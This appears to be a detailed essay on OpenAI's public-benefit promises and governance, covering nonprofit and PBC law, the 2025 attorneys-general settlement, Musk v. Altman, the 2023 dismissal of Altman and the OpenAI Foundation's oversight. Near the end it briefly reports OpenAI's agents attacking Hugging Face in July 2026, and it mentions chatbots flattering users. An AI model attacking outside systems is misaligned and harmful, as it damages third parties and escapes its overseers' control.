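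These methods can give different answers to the example above. If everyone in the three groups voted for their own gain, C would win, because groups 1 and 2 both do best under it. Behind a veil of ignorance, people may choose differently. Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 2,500 participants, using a tree-harvesting game in which some players had better plots than others and an AI assistant could help. People who did not know which plot they would get were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-placed player than to maximise the total harvest. The stakes were small and the game was simple, so this is modest evidence about what anyone would want from AGI, but it suggests that how people are asked affects which reading they support.

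Gabriel's view gives people a stronger claim than Bostrom's does. If reasonable people disagree about whether to choose A, B or C, then a developer who picks B and gives everyone 35 units has still decided for them. OpenAI seems to accept this when it writes that key decisions about AI should follow democratic processes and not be "just made by AI labs". Giving everyone a personal AGI would not make those decisions democratic, because customers who can choose what to ask the system still can't choose whether or when OpenAI releases the next one.

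Many people, however, would rather have the goods than a say in AI policy. Somebody with an untreated disease might happily give up that say for a cure, and people could die if a long consultation delayed one. A say is also worth very little when it is one voice among eight billion. Pettit would answer that people with no power at all cannot count on keeping the goods. That security requires somebody who can stop the developer, but it doesn't require everyone to take part in every decision.

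### Is the phrase too vague to mean anything?

If all five readings fit, a company can pick whichever one supports what it already planned to do. It could defend a price rise by saying it pays for research, and a price cut by saying it widens access. Sarah Kreps, the director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and might not even ask the right questions about how to measure it. If she is right, an executive could make the promise sincerely and not notice that it rules nothing out.

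Vagueness may also be useful to the companies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the promises around AGI concern a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now, and that this keeps attention and investment coming. Broad promises appeal to many different people, and they survive disappointment because the promoter can always reinterpret them. But if a company promises a narrow technology such as insulin and it doesn't work, everyone can see that it has failed.

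Barkett (2026) makes a related criticism about authority in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, which compares two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both essays address humanity in general, present AGI as the next step in history, and suggest that the companies building it are indispensable. Barkett argues that leaders who write like this are claiming the right to act for everyone, though nobody elected them. Both essays prominently describe how AGI will help poor and sick people in developing countries, but those people had no part in deciding what the help should be.

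The argument about authority rests on a close reading of two texts, which Barkett acknowledges can't show whether readers were persuaded. It also doesn't follow that the companies would behave better if they dropped the language. A developer that promised only to make money would have just as much power and give its critics less to quote. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", was never legally binding, as Ortutay notes, but critics have held it against the company for years.

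Charities have long worked under very broad purposes, which is the best reply to the charge that OpenAI's mission is vague. The Rockefeller Foundation was set up in 1913 "to promote the well-being of mankind throughout the world", which is about as vague. Its trustees turned this into specific programmes against hookworm and yellow fever, whose results people could check. One of its scientists, Max Theiler, developed the yellow fever vaccine and won a Nobel Prize for it. Because the purpose was broad, the trustees could also move on to new problems as old ones became less urgent.

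The same foundation also paid for eugenics research in Germany in the 1920s and 1930s, and its trustees could have told themselves that this promoted the well-being of mankind. So a broad purpose can produce excellent work, but it doesn't reliably prevent terrible mistakes. AI companies are also in a harder position than a foundation, because their public purpose competes with their business every day, while a foundation gives its money away and has no shareholders who lose out when it does good.

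A purpose can be clear about whose interests come first even if it is vague about what is good. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the founders created a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. Directors would breach that duty if they knowingly made the public worse off to raise the share price, and recognising the breach would not require a theory of human well-being. On this view, OpenAI lost a definite commitment when it deleted "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", because that phrase concerned whose interests come first and was much easier to apply than "benefits humanity".

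Both sides could agree that more detail would help. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* asked OpenAI to write into its charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. After the recapitalisation, Not For Private Gain's *November Update* set out five indicators to follow over the next year to judge whether OpenAI was serious about its charitable mission.

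In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic partly quantified its commitment by pledging 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a set baseline. At Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, 5% would be worth almost $88 billion. Outsiders can check whether the fund holds the shares, but the additional 2% is at the board's discretion, and Anthropic owns the fund outright. The commitment also specifies how much Anthropic will contribute, but not who will benefit.

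Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* gives examples of results. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, Claude helped an aid team turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. These seem to be real benefits to people who badly need them. But a company that chooses its own examples will choose favorable ones, and applying the no-losers test would also require counting the people who were harmed, such as the translators and programmers who lost their incomes.

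A measurable commitment would need a starting point, a target, a date and an outsider to measure progress, and these would differ for each reading. A developer that took the no-losers test seriously might promise to track the earnings of workers whose jobs its systems replace, and to make up any shortfall for five years. One that gave priority to the worst off might promise that by 2030 people in the poorest countries could use its best model for less than 1% of their income. One that adopted the no-catastrophe reading could agree not to release a model unless outside evaluators put the risk of disaster below a published limit. The Charter's promise not to race already has a measure of this type, since OpenAI says a typical trigger would be a rival project with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

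Precise targets can also measure the wrong thing, as the profit test for AGI did. A company that promises cheap access in poor countries might meet the target with a model too weak to be much use. Charities deal with this by keeping the broad purpose and revising the targets under it, which works as long as the people revising the targets do not profit from making them easier. Kreps told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". If a company can quietly drop a target at that point, the target adds little to the original phrase.

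## What the law asks of a charity and of a public benefit corporation

The law requires a charity's assets to be used for its purpose, and a public official can sue if its directors use them for anything else. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders can sue over the public purpose, and they are rarely the people it is meant to help. OpenAI is now a charity with a PBC underneath it, so its legal duties depend on which of the two is acting and which document covers the decision.

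### Why a nonprofit may not pay out its surplus

A nonprofit may not pay out its surplus to anyone who controls it, such as officers, directors or members. *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the best-known explanation of nonprofits, by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, calls this rule the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit can still pay fair wages and interest on loans, but it must use whatever is left for its work.

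He thought the rule was useful where people can't judge what they are paying for. Someone who pays to send food to a hungry family abroad, for example, can't check whether it arrived. A company selling this service could send half the food and keep the difference for its owners. A relief agency could cheat too, but nobody there could legally keep the money, so the donor has more reason to trust it. The same argument applies to buyers, such as a daughter who pays for her father's nursing home but can't check whether staff answer his bell at night.

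A simplified version of a model by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001) suggests how far this trust should go. Let *s* be what a seller saves by secretly lowering quality, and *b* the guilt and risk of exposure for the person who decides to cheat, measured in dollars. An owner keeps the whole saving, and so cheats when *s* is greater than *b*. A nonprofit's manager can only turn the saving into perks, such as a nicer office or a bigger staff, and values each dollar of perks at some fraction *d* of a dollar in cash, and so cheats when *d* × *s* is greater than *b*. If *b* is $1 million and *d* is 0.2, the owner cheats when the saving is over $1 million and the manager when it is over $5 million, so above $5 million the nonprofit is no safer than the company.

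Research on nursing homes gives the theory some support. In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of the homes' quality. All the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies were less consistent.

Hansmann also thought the rule had drawbacks. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so it has trouble raising capital, and no one stands to profit from running it efficiently. He concluded that the form was worth having only where buyers or donors couldn't easily protect themselves. OpenAI gave the difficulty of raising capital as its reason for setting up a company in 2019.

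### Whether AGI fits Hansmann's argument

The argument fits OpenAI's first donors well. Musk gave the nonprofit about $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He was paying for a benefit to humanity at large, which is even harder to inspect than a food parcel. Researchers who turned down higher salaries elsewhere were in a similar position, though they gave time instead of money.

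It fits paying customers less well. A programmer can run the code a model writes to see whether it works, and switch to a competitor if it doesn't. Some things are harder for a customer to see, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or what the company does with their conversations. But people can't inspect a drug or an aeroplane either, and ordinary companies sell both under regulation.

Many of the people whom AGI puts at risk are neither donors nor customers. Hansmann's theory is about people who pay for something and can't check whether they got it. A farmer who has never used ChatGPT has no contract with OpenAI, but could still suffer if one of its models caused a disaster. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and usually recommend taxes, liability or regulation to deal with it. The rule against distributing a surplus wouldn't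 help the farmer much if the nonprofit served only its customers. To protect the farmer, an organisation needs a purpose that includes bystanders, and somebody must be able to enforce that purpose.

A supporter of nonprofit control could reply that regulators have the same problem as donors, because they depend heavily on what a developer tells them about its own tests, and that a developer with no owners has less to gain by hiding a bad result. This seems right, but the model above suggests that the gain could still be large. If releasing an AI model early is worth $10 billion to its developer, and a manager values the extra staff and prestige at a fifth of that, an early release is still worth $2 billion to the manager.

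The rule also applies only to the nonprofit itself. A charity may own a company, and the company may pay dividends to investors and give shares to its staff. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, AP reported. He can lawfully hold it because the shares are in the company. But Hansmann trusted nonprofits because the people running them could not keep the profits, and that is no longer true of the people who run OpenAI's business.

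### Three legal forms compared

| | Charity | Delaware PBC | Ordinary Delaware company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What directors must serve** | The charitable purpose and the public it should help | A balance of shareholders' returns, the people the company affects and its stated public benefit | The company and its shareholders |
| **Who may sue over a breach** | The attorney general and the charity's own directors; donors only in limited cases | Holders of at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, of $2 million worth if that is less | Any shareholder, on the company's behalf |
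| **What happens to the assets on conversion** | They stay in charitable use, so whoever takes over the business must pay the charity a fair price | They stay in the company, and shareholders can vote to drop the public benefit | They stay in the company, for the shareholders' benefit |

Delaware matters here because most large American companies, including OpenAI, incorporate there. Its PBC law requires less of directors than the word "balance" suggests. Directors meet the duty to balance if they make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest, and which isn't so bad that no sensible person would approve it. They owe no duty to a member of the public merely because the company affects that person. A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit every two years, but it doesn't have to publish the report.

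Suppose a developer could earn $2 billion by releasing a model in March, but its safety staff want to wait until June. An ordinary company's directors can wait if they think an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay. A public benefit corporation's directors can wait to protect the public, even if shareholders lose some money. They can also decide that the $2 billion is worth the risk, and a court would probably accept either choice. A charity's directors may value the $2 billion only as money to spend on the charity's purpose.

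The 2% threshold for suing a PBC is also higher than it looks, because at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% of OpenAI is worth $25 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each hold far more than that, but very few others could bring a case alone. If OpenAI lists its shares, a holding of $2 million will be enough, as it already is at Anthropic. Most people buy shares to make money, and a suit demanding more public benefit would often lose them money, though some of the shareholders able to sue might care more about safety than returns.

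In the 1990s many American nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies, and the law required them to leave the value of the business in charitable hands. When Blue Cross of California converted in 1996, two new health foundations received more than $3 billion, but the public lost control of the insurer. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would similarly have left a rich charity giving money to health care and education, with no say over AGI.

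### What the attorneys general obtained

Whether OpenAI could go through with that plan depended largely on the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had power over its nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation with assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024. Under Delaware law, her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

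In October 2025, Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to OpenAI's revised plan in return for about 20 concessions. Bonta's are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings obtained nearly the same list. The main concessions rest on different documents, which affects who can enforce them. The most important document is the company's certificate of incorporation, often called its charter, which is separate from the OpenAI Charter of 2018.

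| Condition | Where it is written | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The company's certificate | The Foundation; the attorneys general, if its board misuses the power |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The company's certificate | Shareholders, including the Foundation; the attorneys general |
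| The Foundation's safety committee must approve the company's safety decisions and can halt a release | A contract between the Foundation and the company, and a resolution of the Foundation's board | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes | The agreement with California | California's attorney general |

The power to appoint directors comes from a special class of share, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. While it holds these shares, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or create other shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation's board may decide to give up the Class N shares.

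The Foundation's power to remove directors is weaker, because others share it. Holders of two-thirds of the company's shares can also dismiss directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The Foundation had 26% of the shares, so if each share has one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to dismiss directors against its wishes. If new share sales reduced its stake to 15%, they would need about 78%.

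The second condition goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. On safety and security, the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the example above, OpenAI's directors could not treat investors' wish for the $2 billion as a reason to release the model in March. But a director who sincerely believed that OpenAI had to stay ahead of less careful rivals could still argue that the mission needed the revenue, and a court would find it very hard to tell this argument from a concern for shareholders. Shareholders could sue if the directors broke the rule openly, but few would sue to enforce a rule that disregards their own profits, so in practice enforcement falls to the Foundation and the attorneys general.

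Not For Private Gain, the coalition that had opposed the restructuring, considers the safety committee's approval right the biggest improvement on the first plan. The committee can stop even a release that is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair can attend the company's board meetings and see the board's papers but may not sit on the board. The first chair under the new arrangement was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

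This right depends on a contract, and the two parties to a contract can usually change it. OpenAI agreed to send California's attorney general any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after the amendment is made, but it must give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Outsiders can't easily judge how large that authority is, because the memorandum refers to a decision the nonprofit's board made in September 2024, and Not For Private Gain complained in its statement that OpenAI had not published that decision.

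The notice rule covers a change of control, a change to the mission, a cut in the Foundation's special rights, and a move of either headquarters out of California. Once OpenAI has supplied all the required information, Bonta gets 21 days to examine the change, with experts whom the Foundation pays for. He has no veto, so he would then have to persuade a judge to stop the change. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it.

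OpenAI also promised that the company would publish the Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". The Charter contains OpenAI's promise not to race a careful rival, but it isn't in the company's certificate, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to be legally binding. The attorneys general could complain if OpenAI stopped publishing the Charter, but they would have a harder case if it published the Charter and carried on racing.

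The public cannot directly enforce any of these conditions and depends on two elected officials, who also have other concerns. California Attorney General Bonta recorded in the memorandum that OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion of economic benefit a year. The first undertaking listed is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. Even if Bonta is willing to sue a large local employer, a future attorney general may not be.

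### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried to enforce the mission another way, by arguing that his donations gave him a right to sue. He filed a case in California state court in February 2024, withdrew it, and filed again in federal court that August. Bonta, whose right to sue was not in doubt, declined to join him.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, a court may treat the recipient as a trustee, who can use it only for that purpose. Musk said he had given money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone, and that Altman and Brockman had used the money to build a business. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block OpenAI's conversion straight away, but offered a fast trial. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion if the gifts had created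 a charitable trust.

In October 2025, OpenAI filed a motion to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, meaning no legal right to bring the claim, and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). Standing is a serious obstacle for donors because the usual view is that they give up their rights along with their money. Otherwise, a charity might have to defend its decisions against everyone who had ever given it anything. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk's lawyers relied on a statute that they said lets a donor sue if the charity had asked for the gift. The two sides were still filing arguments about this after the trial began.

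On 17 April 2026, Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides for "constantly shifting" positions and doubted that she had the authority to give Musk what he wanted (Atkins, 2026, *'Constantly Shifting'*). Musk narrowed his case before the trial by dropping his fraud claims on 25 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He still claimed breach of charitable trust, which he accused Microsoft of aiding, and unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and Brockman had made themselves rich at the charity's expense. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and award damages to OpenAI's charity.

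The three-week trial took place in Oakland. Musk told the jury that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Brockman about a journal from OpenAI's early days, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, had tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla, and had stopped funding it when they refused. Altman said they had founded OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI.

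The nine-member jury's verdict was only advisory, because American judges normally decide claims such as breach of trust themselves. Judge Gonzalez Rogers could accept or reject it. The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue, so his claim depended on a breach that he had discovered no earlier than about August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers said he was much too late, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the company had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. He said that investment had led OpenAI to remove its profit caps.

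On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously agreed with OpenAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence about damages without them. Musk's expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to announce the verdict, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict that day and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft.

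Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached one. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision, it's a substantive one", because it meant Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. But the jurors only had to find that Musk had sued too late, and they could have found that even if they thought OpenAI had betrayed its purpose in 2019. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reasonably describes the core question of the case as unanswered.

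Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would encourage people "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that in late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on competition law. No ruling on an appeal had emerged by early December, but these cases often take more than a year. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would find an appeal difficult. When he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury on those. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported her saying that there was so much evidence for the finding that she "was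 prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to show that he had standing, that a trust existed and that OpenAI had breached it. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise, but fairly good evidence about how hard it is for a donor to enforce one. Few other donors could have afforded to sue, and Musk, who is the richest person in the world and had given more than almost anyone, still didn't get an answer from the court.

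The attorneys general have more time to sue. California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, and Musk's delay doesn't count against the state. But Bonta has promised not to object to the recapitalisation, as long as the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and complete. To sue, he would probably need to show that the information was inaccurate or incomplete, or base his case on something other than the recapitalisation.

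### Two assessments of the settlement

Under OpenAI's plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no special rights, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their power over the business. The final version gave both the nonprofit and the attorneys general a role in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and several lawyers and campaigners, concluded that this version was "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but a great improvement on the first plan.

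The coalition thought the public lost a lot when OpenAI changed its structure. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business, and the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission has to come first only on safety and security. Not For Private Gain gives lobbying as an example of a decision this rule might not cover. If a proposed law would make AI safer but cost OpenAI money, the directors might be free to weigh shareholders' returns when deciding whether to oppose it. The Foundation also lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds.

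The coalition also worried about the overlap between the two boards. When the new structure began, every director of the Foundation but one was also a director of the company. If the Foundation had considered dismissing the company's directors, most of its board would have been deciding whether to dismiss themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two directors would sit only on the Foundation's board. It also agreed that the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers would give those on both boards annual training in their separate duties. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart.

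The coalition thought oversight might improve in one respect. The attorneys general used to have broad powers over OpenAI but no routine for using them. Under the new terms, senior company staff meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, Foundation board members are available twice a year, and the company must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. It is also easier for an official to show that OpenAI failed to publish a report than to show that its directors were disloyal to humanity.

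Musk's side took a much harsher view, that insiders had taken a business away from the charity that owned it. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. He argued that the museum's remaining stake of about a quarter of the shop didn't make up for this. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk had known this. Savitt said after the verdict that OpenAI still is "a not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The Foundation does still appoint the company's directors, and its shares in the company have made it one of the richest charities in the world.

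The comparison with a museum is misleading in one way. A museum owns its Picassos before it opens a shop, but the company built most of what OpenAI now sells, including ChatGPT, after 2019 and largely with investors' money. Microsoft alone invested about a hundred times as much as all the donors had given. If OpenAI had relied on donations, its charity would probably own something much less valuable today.

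But in 2019 the charity gave the company its name, its first researchers and their work, and investors accepted caps on their profits and control by a nonprofit. Under those terms, all profit above the caps belonged to the charity, no matter how much of the growth the investors had paid for. In October 2025 the charity gave up that claim, and much of its control, in exchange for shares. This looks more like a sale than a theft, and whether the price was fair depends on how much profit people expected above the caps.

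A fair sale also needs a seller who can refuse. Altman was on the charity's board while he ran the company that wanted the change, and nearly all of the charity's directors later joined the new company's board. The attorneys general were better placed to refuse on the public's behalf, and their pressure helped end the first plan. They negotiated over the second plan in private, so the public can read the terms they accepted but not the ones they sought and failed to get.

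## How far mission bodies have controlled OpenAI and Anthropic

The attorneys general left the OpenAI Foundation with considerable legal power over the company, but legal power does not guarantee control. OpenAI's nonprofit board had even more of it in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within five days.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a mission body, meaning a body that sits above or beside a company to protect its stated purpose. For such a body to control the company, it needs at least five things:

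- Appointment: it can choose and remove the people who run the company.
- Veto: it can stop a particular decision, such as the release of a model, without replacing anyone.
- Information: it finds out what the company is doing in time to act.
- Independence: its members don't lose money, work or status by opposing the company.
- Survival: if it uses its powers, nobody can force it to back down.

A weakness in one part can make the others useless. For example, trustees who can dismiss every director still can't prevent an accident if they don't know about the danger beforehand.

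### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's whole business. Investors had no vote in choosing the board, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on it. Three of the six directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

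Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did much to start the dismissal. In October 2025 he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had been thinking for at least a year about removing Altman. When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it by disappearing email because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussion if Altman heard about it. Many of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

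Toner, one of the outside directors, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026).

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed him.

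Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors would not give staff examples of his lack of candour. Murati was by then trying to bring him back, so on Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

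Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

OpenAI's board had ample power to make appointments and veto decisions. It was poorly informed, if the testimony is right, and half its members were executives of the company they were supervising. It still managed to dismiss Altman, but it could not survive doing so, because OpenAI couldn't operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers, and the board couldn't make the staff stay or Microsoft keep providing the computers. Microsoft already had copies of OpenAI's models under its licence, so employees who moved there could expect to carry on with much the same work. Many employees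 were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the buyers might well have withdrawn if Altman had not returned.

Others conclude that the board acted badly and the staff were right to resist. The directors removed a popular chief executive without warning and then gave the staff almost nothing to judge the decision by. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and the directors inexperienced. He had relied heavily on Murati's material and had not checked all of it with the others involved. By his account, within days the directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that its collapse could be consistent with the mission. Many employees would find that answer reckless, but it was at least a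 defensible reading of the mission, because the Charter never required OpenAI to build AGI itself.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. In March 2024 it concluded that the directors had acted in good faith and within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products had not been the cause. The review is not decisive, because the new directors had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back and they published only a summary. If it is right about the cause, investors overruled a decision about whether to trust Altman rather than a decision to hold back a dangerous model.

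The staff's behaviour doesn't show whether the board lost because of financial pressure or its own mistakes. People would have signed the letter if they feared for their shares, and also if they thought the board had made a terrible mistake. Many probably had both motives. If financial pressure was the cause, a new mission body would need protection from investors and suppliers. But if the board's mistakes were the cause, it would be dangerous to create a new body that nobody could resist. In either case, the board would have had a better chance if it had explained itself.

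### The OpenAI Foundation since October 2025

The recapitalisation gave the Foundation clearer rights to information, in addition to its right to appoint the company's directors and its safety committee's veto. Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation must have access to the company's advanced research, models and employees, which should make it harder for the company to surprise the Foundation as it surprised the old board.

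The weakest part of the Foundation's control is its independence from the company, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September 2026. If both wanted to remove one of the company's directors, they would need the votes of four of the other nine for a majority.

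Christiano is still a serious appointment. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Not For Private Gain had listed five indicators it would use to judge the new structure, and one was a new director with expertise in safety. The others were directors who took their separate duties seriously, a chief executive for the nonprofit who was independent of the company, a well-staffed safety committee and more openness with the public.

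Critics who had written to Bonta in May 2026 about OpenAI's board were much less impressed. In October 2026, a year after the settlement, they published *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades OpenAI on its legal duties. They judged that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control but not the intent. OpenAI had taken most of its allotted year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment came amid an uproar over OpenAI's security incidents, and the critics thought it looked like public relations. They may be right about the timing, but an appointment made for publicity can still give the board a director who disagrees with the company.

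The critics also object to business deals between OpenAI and companies in which its directors have a stake:

- About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in it.
- OpenAI has discussed buying electricity from the fusion company Helion, in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion.
- Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

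Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

None of this proves that OpenAI overpaid, since it would need chips and electricity whoever owned the suppliers. Companies usually deal with such conflicts by having the director disclose the interest and stay out of the decision. The settlement also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and keeps Altman and other non-independent directors off the audit, pay and nominations committees. But the company's board decides who counts as independent. And because the company's and charity's boards overlap, someone with a stake in a supplier may also have to help judge, on the charity's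 behalf, whether a deal with that supplier serves humanity.

The Foundation also has a financial interest. Almost all its wealth is in the company's shares, and it will receive more of them if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the safety committee to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. Removing the overlapping directors would not solve this problem, because even a director with no other ties to OpenAI might reasonably want the charity to have more money.

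OpenAI's position is that the nonprofit is still in charge. When the recapitalisation was complete, Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and now had a direct path to major resources, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI has also met the attorneys general's deadline for the second director. A defender could add that directors who sit on both boards know what is going on because they attend the company's meetings, while the outside directors of 2023 complained that they did not know. Giving outsiders more seats would make the Foundation more independent but might leave it less well informed, unless it also had its own staff.

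The safety committee clearly needs staff. *Not For Private Gain* called it unrealistic to expect a few part-time directors to supervise thousands of employees working on a fast-moving frontier technology, and recommended giving the committee full-time staff and outside experts. The *OpenAI Report Card* doubts that the committee has enough. It also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but this is an exaggeration, because OpenAI closed the first two teams on the list, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The list does include the Preparedness team, which the report card says OpenAI dissolved just before OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026.

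Examples of the Foundation overruling the company are hard to find. No public report describes the committee stopping a release or the Foundation removing a director. OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. The Foundation has used its power to appoint directors. In July 2026 two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. Their backgrounds suit a company preparing to sell shares to the public more obviously than a charity meant to restrain that company.

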